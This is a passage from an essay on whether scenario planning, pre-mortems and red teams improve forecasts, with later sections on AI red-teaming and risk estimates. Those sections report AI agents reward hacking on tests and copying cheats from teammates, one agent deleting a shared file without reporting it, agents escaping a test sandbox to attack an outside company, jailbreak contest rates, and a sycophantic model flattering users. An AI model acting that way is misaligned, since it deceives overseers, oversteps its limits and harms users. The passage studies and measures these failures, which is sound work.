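Experts were less likely to change judgements they had started out certain about. At the port, they changed 37% of those judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. They may have dismissed scenarios that contradicted them. But an expert who is already certain cannot become more confident after reading a scenario that agrees with her, so some of the difference would appear even if she were as open to persuasion as anyone else.

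In the workshop for the third organisation, a federal agency, 27 experts chose between rigid and flexible ways to spend money on different types of infrastructure. The share of their recommendations for the most rigid option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility is useful to an organisation that can't tell which future it will face, so this shift may well have improved the plans even if nobody became better at predicting freight traffic.

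### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored forecasts of political and economic events that he had collected from experts over almost 20 years. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller and often conflicting ideas. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They were also more willing to consider that they might be wrong, which scenario exercises are meant to encourage.

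Tetlock then had some of the experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada and of the Japanese economy. Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts first estimated whether the country would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then gave probabilities to a large number of more specific futures, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

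Support theory predicts this kind of excess, but probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. Suppose a bookmaker sells one ticket for each possible future and pays $100 only on the ticket for the future that happens. An expert who believed those probabilities would think $158 a fair price for the whole set, although it can never pay more than $100.

The exercise also made the experts less accurate. According to Econlib's (2006) discussion of the chapter, they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories and so made smaller errors. Tetlock argues that the stories are vivid and their plots believable, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". An open-minded specialist can probably think of a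 convincing route to almost any outcome.

Scaling the probabilities back at the end so that they add up to 100% is a common remedy, according to Collins. He says that the foxes still tended not to return to their original estimates, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. An expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise she still gives unity 80%, but her probabilities for the various routes to a break-up add up to 78%, which makes 158% in all. She divides everything by 1.58:

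| | Before | After the scenarios | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Canada breaks up | 20% | 78% | 49% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |
| Brier score if Canada stays together | 0.04 | | 0.24 |

Her numbers are consistent again, but her score is about six times worse. Scaling would have restored her first estimate only if the exercise had inflated her estimates of both outcomes by the same factor, but the scenarios gave her many ways to imagine a break-up and few new ways to imagine continued unity. If she had written down her first estimate, she could at least have asked what she had learned that justified moving from 20% to 49%.

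The loss of accuracy is less well established than the faulty totals, because it depends on the outcomes of two cases. One was Canada, where Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by about one percentage point. If a few more had voted the other way, high probabilities for secession would have looked accurate. An exercise that makes people take change more seriously will improve forecasts about countries that change and make other forecasts worse.

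Collins is right that people who recommend pre-mortems and red teams should also take note of these results. But in an ordinary pre-mortem, unlike in Tetlock's exercise, the team lists causes of failure without giving each one a probability, so there are no probabilities to add up to more than 100%.

### A lesson in scenarios for tournament forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked on one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

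In the first year of the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each lesson took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, invent incoherent stories or assign probabilities totaling more than 100% to a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence.

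Forecasters also worked under different conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some belonged to teams that shared information online. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

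| Forecasters | Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

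Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still (p = 0.026 for the difference between the two types of training). Scenario training helped most in the first week, especially in teams. By the last week, teams with scenario training were slightly less accurate than untrained teams, perhaps because news about the event had become more useful than imagining what might happen.

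Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, looked again at the first year, counting only the 384 people who had tried more than 30 questions. Forecasters without training scored 0.42 on average, and the two trained groups, each given a different lesson, both scored 0.38.

An improvement from 0.42 to 0.38 is real but modest. For yes-or-no questions, it corresponds to a fall from 0.21 to 0.19 on the scale that runs from 0 to 1. The square root of that score, a typical distance between forecast and outcome, falls from about 46 percentage points to 44. That is still a good result for 45 minutes of training, and it lasted for months.

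### Whether the sum rule made the difference

The tournament forecasters had learned to avoid the mistake Tetlock's experts made. Their lesson on scenarios began with the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, which may suggest that scenarios improve forecasts as long as people follow this rule.

However, the rule probably can't explain much of the improvement. Most of the tournament's questions had two possible answers, and forecasters entered only the chance that the event would happen. The rest of the 100% automatically went to the other answer, so untrained forecasters couldn't exceed 100% on these questions either, and they still did worse. The rule may have helped people organize their thoughts before they entered the number, but Chang and colleagues tested the lesson as a whole, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

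The warning against predicting too much change may have been more important, since Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to changes that never happened. The form of the question could also matter, because Tetlock's experts had to put a number on every branch of a scenario, while tournament forecasters could think through as many branches as they liked before giving a single answer. A team can copy the tournament by asking for one probability of failure at the end of a workshop and not assigning probabilities to individual scenarios.

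The two studies also differ in what participants did. Tetlock's experts worked through long, elaborate stories about a couple of subjects. The volunteers had a short lesson and then made forecasts on dozens of questions, which stayed open for about three months on average. They could revise their forecasts at any time, so a volunteer carried away by a story in the first week could correct the mistake in the fifth. Someone estimating the chance of a disaster in the 2030s gets much less feedback from events.

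After the first year, the project merged the two lessons into one, so the later results don't show what scenarios added. The combined lesson improved scores by 12% in the second year. In the third year, the researchers added material on politics, including advice to keep "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" in mind. The gains were 6% that year and 7% the next. The questions and many of the participants had changed by then, so the new material may not be the reason for the smaller gains.

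The fourth year allows a rough comparison between imagining surprises and looking up past frequencies, because trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes (groups of similar past events) scored significantly better. Forecasters cited wildcards (possible surprises) in 400 explanations, which showed no significant link with accuracy (p = 0.60). Better forecasters may have been more likely to use comparison classes, so the classes may not have caused the better scores. But the results don't support the idea that thinking about wildcards makes a forecast more accurate.

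Some of the benefit of a workshop may come from bringing people together. In the first year of the tournament, teams were more accurate than people who could only see other people's forecasts, who in turn were more accurate than people who worked alone. Within teams, members who wrote more comments tended to have better scores. Mellers and colleagues credit the sharing of news and reasons. If an organisation's forecasts improve after a scenario workshop, an afternoon of ordinary discussion might have improved them just as much.

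### Planning backwards from the finish

People usually expect to finish projects sooner than they do, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Asking them about possible problems doesn't reliably correct this. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) lists earlier experiments in which people predicted later finishing times after thinking about obstacles, and others in which they didn't. In one of the latter, people wrote scenarios that differed from their original plans but left their predictions unchanged. They may have wanted to finish early so much that they found reasons to dismiss the problems they had just described.

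Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which people start with the last step of a project and work back to the present. Like a pre-mortem, it starts from an imagined ending, but the ending is success. In the last of their four experiments, 187 people each chose a project they had to finish within two weeks, such as painting a canvas or writing a performance report. Some planned it backwards, some forwards and some in whatever order they liked. They then predicted how many days before the deadline they would finish. Two weeks later, 125 reported that they had finished and when.

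| Days before the deadline | Backward | Forward | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted finish | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Actual finish | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Excess optimism | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Backward planners showed almost none of the usual optimism. They listed no more steps than the others and expected no more obstacles, so counting the problems they named would not have revealed the benefit.

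Wiese and colleagues conclude that planning backwards made people's predictions more realistic without changing when they finished. But it may have improved the predictions, helped people finish earlier, or both. Measured against when they finished, backward planners' predictions were 1.03 days less optimistic than those of people who planned in any order. Only 0.18 days of this difference came from predicting a later finish, and the other 0.85 came from finishing earlier. Compared with forward planners, 1.09 days of the difference came from the prediction and 0.66 from the finish. The differences in finishing times weren't statistically significant, but neither were the differences in predictions among people who finished.

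The results also leave out everyone who hadn't finished or didn't answer the second questionnaire. This probably removed some of the most optimistic predictions, and it removed more people from the group that planned in any order (26 of 64) than from the group that planned backward (17 of 61). The true difference in optimism could therefore be larger than the one in the table.

Despite these doubts, the experiment has an advantage over most research on pre-mortems because the researchers later asked what had happened, which is easy with two-week projects. But backward planning suits tasks that people control and know how to complete, so it offers little help with estimating whether someone else's AI system will fail.

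### Pre-mortem prompts and failure checks for language models

Language models make it much easier to test these techniques on forecasts, since a researcher can give a model the same question with and without an instruction to imagine failure. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues did this with models from 2024. The pre-mortem instruction lowered the Brier score by 0.008, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Newer models are far more capable, so they may respond differently.

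Reber and colleagues found a mismatch between the questions models named in advance and those on which their forecasts differed, which may help explain the weak effect. A model given a pre-mortem prompt may likewise list reasons its forecast might be wrong and then not use them to reach its answer.

Checking for failures did improve a model's plans in the SIMMER tests, probably because the model could fix the failures it found, for example by adding a missing step. When forecasting a basketball game, identifying that free throws might decide the result doesn't show which team will make them.

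### Better plans without better forecasts

A scenario exercise can help planners even when most of the problems it raises are false alarms, because false alarms harm a planner much less than a forecaster. Suppose a pre-mortem on a coding agent produces ten suspected faults, each costing $10,000 to check, and one turns out to be a real fault that would have caused $1 million of damage. The ten checks cost $100,000, including $90,000 for the false alarms, so the company is still $900,000 better off. A forecaster who adds three percentage points to her risk estimate for each suspected fault, before anyone has checked them, raises it by 30 points, 27 of them for faults that don't exist.

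Planners can also manage with rough probabilities when a precaution is cheap. Spending $10,000 on a check that would prevent $1 million of damage is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 1%. The planner makes the same decision whether the chance is 3% or 15%, but a forecaster's score depends on which figure she gives.

Many scenario planners are content with this, as Wack was at Shell. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) recommends scenarios for learning and better decisions.

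One example comes from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 its new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Yet the integrator idea caught on in the discussions that followed, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry. The leaders didn't need to agree on the probability of commercial spaceflight to start preparing for it. But this is one case, told by a long-serving insider after private companies had begun to carry astronauts, and misleading scenarios are less likely to be published in a journal.

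Scenarios do not always lead to better plans either. Chermack and colleagues also describe a review of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or how the scenarios had affected their strategy. Only some had made concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management, and the exercise may have had little effect on the others.

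Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, argue for combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenario planners tend to believe there are too many possible futures to judge more than whether each is plausible, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. One way to combine the two approaches is for a workshop to name signposts, which are early signs that a scenario is unfolding. If the scenario is that a widely used AI system causes a series of accidents, a signpost might be that a government orders a company to withdraw a product within the next year. Forecasters can put a probability on that, and anyone can score the forecast a year later. If people who attended the workshop do better on many such questions than people who didn't, the workshop has improved their forecasts of the early steps, though they could still be badly wrong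 about how often those steps lead to disaster.

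## Red teams in government, companies and AI laboratories

In a pre-mortem or scenario workshop, many of the people criticising a plan want it to succeed. An organisation gives its red team permission to be hostile. The team may criticise the plan more harshly, but colleagues can also dismiss its criticism more easily, because a red team would have attacked any plan.

### Assigned and sincere opposition

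The smallest red team is a devil's advocate, one person who argues against the option a group prefers, whatever her own view. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative. Researchers have tested both since the 1970s, usually by comparing them with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation without organised opposition.

The management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also write that both techniques had improved groups' performance compared with the expert approach, in which nobody challenges the advice. But that approach is easy to improve on, and doing well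 on a decision task does not mean estimating probabilities accurately.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared people who play the part of a critic with people who really disagree. In an early study, participants who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for the view they already held. This might have been because they didn't know what the devil's advocate actually believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the position she had to argue, and one known to disagree with it. They measured the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with.

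The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even a devil's advocate who believed what she was saying had less effect, so the problem seems to be that the role was assigned. Listeners may treat an assigned speech as a formality and feel, after hearing it, that they have dealt with the objections. A team could then lower its estimate of the risk after a devil's advocate session, although it has learned only that one appointed critic failed to persuade anyone.

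These findings are compatible. Assigned criticism seems to be better than none, and sincere criticism seems to be better than assigned criticism. One reason may be that sincere dissenters have often seen a reason to oppose the plan, so their objecting is itself evidence. By the likelihood-ratio argument, an appointed critic's objecting is almost no evidence, and only the content of the objection should change an estimate.

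Organisations would still rather appoint a critic. In Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), Nemeth complains that people want to "clone the stimulating effects of dissent" without the conflict and dislike that come with it. A company that is about to release a coding agent could at least ask its staff privately how likely a serious failure is, and put the most worried on the red team. It shouldn't then adopt the red team's estimate, because it chose the members for their pessimism.

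### Structured techniques in intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies adopted organised criticism on a large scale after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their analysts learn structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for questioning their own reasoning, and a 2004 law requires agencies to use them. The techniques include devil's advocacy, scenarios and Team A/Team B exercises, in which two groups argue for competing conclusions. They also include the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every explanation they can think of, compare each with the evidence and favour the one the evidence contradicts least.

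In 2014, RAND Corporation researchers asked managers, analysts and methods specialists how well structured analytic techniques were working in the U.S. intelligence community. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) reports that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made. Agencies graded samples of finished papers for quality, but the graders did not try to assess their accuracy.

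Advocates of the techniques relied mostly on what they call face validity, meaning that a technique is designed to counter a known error in human thinking and appears to do so. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant experiments, with mixed results.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Military Intelligence College, 2000 | Accuracy of analysts who tested hypotheses in a structured way | Marked improvement in one trial, little effect in another |
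| MITRE, 2004 | Confirmation bias among people who analysed competing hypotheses | Less bias, but only among people without an intelligence background |
| Tetlock, 2005 | Accuracy of experts' forecasts after scenarios | Worse |

In response to Tetlock's result, defenders of the techniques say that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable aim, but if scenarios also make analysts' forecasts worse, the policymakers who read those forecasts should know.

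Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, later tested the analysis of competing hypotheses by giving intelligence analysts a problem with known probabilities. Analysts who had just learned the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61% with no extra effort from the analysts.

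RAND's researchers also read 63 intelligence papers, of which 18 showed signs of a structured technique. Those 18 covered a broader range of possible outcomes. Most of the others described one future in which current trends continued. However, the broader range is weak evidence of higher quality, because a paper built on four scenarios will almost by definition cover more outcomes than a paper with one forecast. Analysts may also have used scenarios mainly for especially uncertain subjects. The researchers did not check which papers turned out to be right.

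One of the 63 papers closely resembled a pre-mortem. Analysts from several agencies assumed that a harmful event had happened and worked out what could have triggered it, who might have been responsible and how they might have done it. They gave no probability, because the method doesn't require one. Artner and colleagues considered the paper a strong warning, and it may have been. But research on the unpacking effect suggests that an official who reads a detailed account of how something could happen will think it more likely, and this paper gave no probability to compare with that impression. Some analysts argue that probabilities draw attention away from less likely futures, while others argue that policymakers need them.

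Nobody can tell whether a technique has overcorrected for a bias without scoring its results. In *Restructuring Structured Techniques in Intelligence Analysis* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock questioned whether the techniques improve analysis at all when, in the words of UT Austin, there are no "reliable metrics for gauging possible overcorrection". The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored, for example, were underconfident. If a red team had made them doubt themselves further, their managers could easily have mistaken the extra caution for rigour.

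The Canadian forecasts also show that an agency can measure accuracy. RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that analysts would judge the future better if agencies combined structured techniques with forecasting methods. Even if their judgment did not improve, agencies could score forecasts that stated probabilities.

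### Open-ended red teaming and fixed tests

AI companies use red teams to produce two kinds of evidence. In open-ended red teaming, people look for any way to make a system misbehave and list the failures they find. This can reveal failures that nobody expected, but it doesn't measure how often a system fails. In a fixed test, researchers choose the situations beforehand, put every system through them several times and report how often each system fails. The test only covers situations that its designers thought of.

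The security startup Gray Swan does both kinds of work. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tracker's fixed tests covers reward hacking, or cheating, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that passes the check without doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has run it on 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

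| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so harder tasks don't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash came last. The gap between the top and bottom models is also much too large to be luck. Smaller differences are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and five runs of a scenario can easily miss occasional cheating. A model that cheats one time in ten has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of the five runs (0.9⁵).

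Before this test, someone choosing a model might have had no better guide than the developers' claims. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The results can greatly change an estimate of which of two agents is more likely to cheat. It is harder to estimate how often either will cheat at a particular company.

### From a rate under test to a rate in use

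An agent's cheating rate in use depends on what people ask it to do:

rate in use = Σ (share of tasks of each kind × cheating rate on that kind)

Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks that contain an easy loophole and on 0.5% of all others. A test made up only of tasks with loopholes will show a cheating rate of 40%. The model will cheat on about 1.3% of tasks at a company where one task in fifty has a loophole, and on about 20% at a company where half do. A confidence interval for the test result doesn't cover this difference, because it reflects chance variation, not a mismatch between the test scenarios and a company's work.

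The rate of cheating on each kind of task can also change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

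A company could therefore choose a model with a very low score, let hundreds of copies share their work, and see far more cheating than the score suggested. A test of agents working alone would not reveal this. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found cheating in 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% of the rest, so the overall rate of cheating would depend heavily on how the company connected its agents.

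The measured rate may be wrong, because a successful cheat looks like honest work. Researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both can be unreliable. It instead plants loopholes in the tasks that set off an automatic signal when an agent uses them. This method reliably counts cheating through the planted loopholes, but not through any that the designers failed to notice. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheats. For example, if a monitor catches 80% of cheats and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%.

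Even if a test measured a model's cheating rate exactly, a risk estimate would also need to account for how many cheats are caught and how often the rest cause harm. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month and cheat on 1.3% of them, or 130 tasks. Reviewers catch 90% of the cheats, so 13 get through, and one in a hundred of those causes a serious incident. The company should expect about 1.6 serious incidents a year, and the chance of at least one is 79%. If the reviewers caught 99% instead, the chance would fall to about 14%, but a test of the model doesn't measure how many cheats reviewers catch.

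Cheating in tests may still be a sign of something worse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this argument in a headline, which says that a model that cheats when little is at stake should be expected to cause greater trouble when a lot is. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. It is therefore reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk from a model that cheats often, although the size of the increase is unclear. Vaid's results also give reason not to assume that a model that rarely cheats in one setting will rarely cheat in others.

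### A list without a denominator

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agent failures that users posted on public sites, and sorts them with a language model. In 622 of them an agent did something destructive, and in 217 it cheated. The model rated 121 of the incidents severe, meaning that they caused irreversible or critical harm.

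Those 217 reports make up 6.0% of the total. This figure is the share of complaints that concern cheating, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the rates in Gray Swan's table. To find out how often agents cheat, one would also need to know how many tasks they carried out and how many of the failures people noticed and posted. The 121 severe incidents would amount to about one for every 83,000 tasks if agents carried out ten million tasks, or one for every 83 million if they carried out ten billion. If only one victim in a hundred posted about it, both rates would be a hundred times too low.

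The share of reported incidents that are severe is also unreliable. People may be more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy edit, which would make failures look worse than they usually are. They may also complain readily about small annoyances or keep quiet about disasters that embarrass their employers, which would make failures look milder. A growing number of reports might mean that agents are getting worse, or only that more people are using them.

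An open-ended red team's list of failures has similar gaps. If ten testers find 40 failures in a week, a manager can't tell whether the system is fragile or the testers are good, and a second week would almost certainly produce more. The list does show that certain failures are possible, and one confirmed case is enough for that. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Before then, a safety team might have left "the test itself harms an outsider" off its list. Afterwards it had good reason to add it, but a single event gave it little idea of how likely such harm was.

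A red team can partly fill the gap by recording its effort. Gray Swan does this in its public contests, where anyone can try to break a model's safeguards. The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

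These figures are useful for comparing models, but the denominator is messages from people competing for prizes. Few ordinary customers try to break a model, and a determined criminal might be more patient or more skilled than the average contestant. Some of the 157,308 breaks also repeat the same failure, since one successful idea can work many times.

It also matters whether a success rate is per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that reads "2.8%" as the chance that an attacker gets through will greatly underestimate the risk if attackers can keep trying. In practice attempts are not independent, because some attackers are much better than others and people learn from their failures.

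Lists of possible failures work best when followed by fixed tests. A red team or a collection of user reports reveals a failure that nobody had been testing for, researchers write scenarios for it, and a fixed test then measures how often each model fails in that way. Until researchers have written the scenarios and run the test, the failure is something to investigate, and a forecaster has little reason to give it much more than a share of the probability she reserves for unlisted failures.

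### What OpenAI's testers noticed

Finding a failure helps little if the people in charge do not act on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a decision to overrule testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

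Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved, but no test for sycophancy.

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's testers listed sycophancy as a finding, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Managers had to weigh this vague unease against encouraging numbers, and they released the update because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had sensed something that its other measures missed.

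OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Lack of imagination was therefore not the main problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the case, calls for a massive brainstorming session about other ways models might fail, followed by tests for each. The tests would be valuable, but a pre-mortem before this update would probably have listed flattery among its first entries without giving managers any more evidence about whether the model flattered people.

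OpenAI also seems to have given the user trials too much weight. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trials used the same ratings as one of their measures. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well in such trials, as would a model that had really improved, so the good result did little to show which had happened. The testers who felt uneasy about the model were judging it by different standards.

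To judge before the release how much the testers' unease should count, OpenAI would have needed a record of how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier releases and how often problems had followed. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. The testers' warning would be strong evidence if they had been uneasy about this update alone, but weak evidence if they had been uneasy about all five and only one had gone wrong. OpenAI's account contains no such record, and nobody had attached a probability to the warning, so the case can't show whether hands-on testers are good forecasters. Accounts of the cause also vary. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed unintended effects of the instructions that the company had given the model at launch.

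OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics are good. This should prevent some bad releases, but it will also delay some harmless ones. OpenAI will learn whether the balance is right only if someone records what the testers expected.

### Predictions before red-team results

A proposal from August 2026 would create that kind of record. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that managers may approve AI systems because the safety documents are polished, without really understanding them. They want the decision-maker to demonstrate her understanding, and they work through how she might do so at a fictional robotics company that is considering letting an AI agent write its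 product code.

Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for the head of product development but have not tried them out. She would have to explain the system to a colleague without notes, find errors planted in an analysis, and predict how the risks would change if, for example, the number of human reviewers were halved. In one test, she would write down a prediction and a confidence level before each red-team result arrives, then compare the prediction with the result.

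The exercise was meant to show whether a manager understands her system. It would also produce a series of probabilities with known outcomes, which most research on red teams lacks. For example, a red team might make 20 attempts to get harmful code past the company's reviewers, each by a different route, with the manager predicting the result of each attempt.

| Her stated chance that the red team succeeds | Attempts | Successes |
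|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 40% | 6 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 |

Her Brier score is 0.21, better than the 0.25 she would have earned by saying 50% every time. She can tell weak defences from strong ones, since the red team succeeded most often where she expected it to. But she is too optimistic, because she gave the red team a 33% chance on average and it succeeded half the time. Adding 17 percentage points to every forecast would have improved her score to 0.18. When she next estimates the chance that harmful code will get past her reviewers, her colleagues have a reason to adjust the figure upwards.

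Twenty predictions are too few to be sure of this. Even if her 10% forecasts were calibrated, the red team would have about a 7% chance of succeeding three or more times out of ten. A company with one large red-team exercise a year would need decades to build a useful record. Fixed tests could provide results faster. Gray Swan's reports on four models released between 12 and 18 November 2026 contain 41 results, and a safety team could have made a prediction about each one beforehand. However, results for the same model tend to rise and fall together, so 41 predictions about four models provide less evidence than 41 predictions about 41 different models.

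The predictions have to be specific enough to turn out false, such as "The red team will get at least one harmful change into the product within two weeks." Without knowing anything, a manager can be 95% confident that "the red team will find some problems", because that prediction always comes true. The manager should also have no say in how hard the red team tries, or she could make her own optimistic forecasts come true.

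With a small addition, a company could use the same procedure to test whether pre-mortems improve estimates. Before each result arrives, the manager writes down a probability. She then tosses a coin to decide whether her team spends half an hour on a pre-mortem or on ordinary discussion, and afterwards writes down a second probability. Nobody changes the system in between, so both probabilities refer to the same outcome. After 50 or 100 results, the company could see whether pre-mortems had improved her Brier score more than discussion had, or had only made her more pessimistic.

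A manager who becomes good at predicting red-team results may still be poor at predicting accidents. Many accidents, unlike red-team attacks, involve no attacker. Red-team results also arrive within weeks, which gives her practice that she will never get on rare disasters. To check whether the skill carries over, she could also forecast events in the first three months after a release, such as whether the company will have to withdraw an update, and score those forecasts separately.

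## Exercises and elicited probabilities about AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it, whereas a company can score its forecasts of red-team results within weeks. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how estimates of extinction risk change when people hear more arguments or spend weeks debating the risk. They have to rely on related questions that have already resolved to judge whether these changes make the estimates more accurate.

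### An hour of arguments at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction threat. He spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

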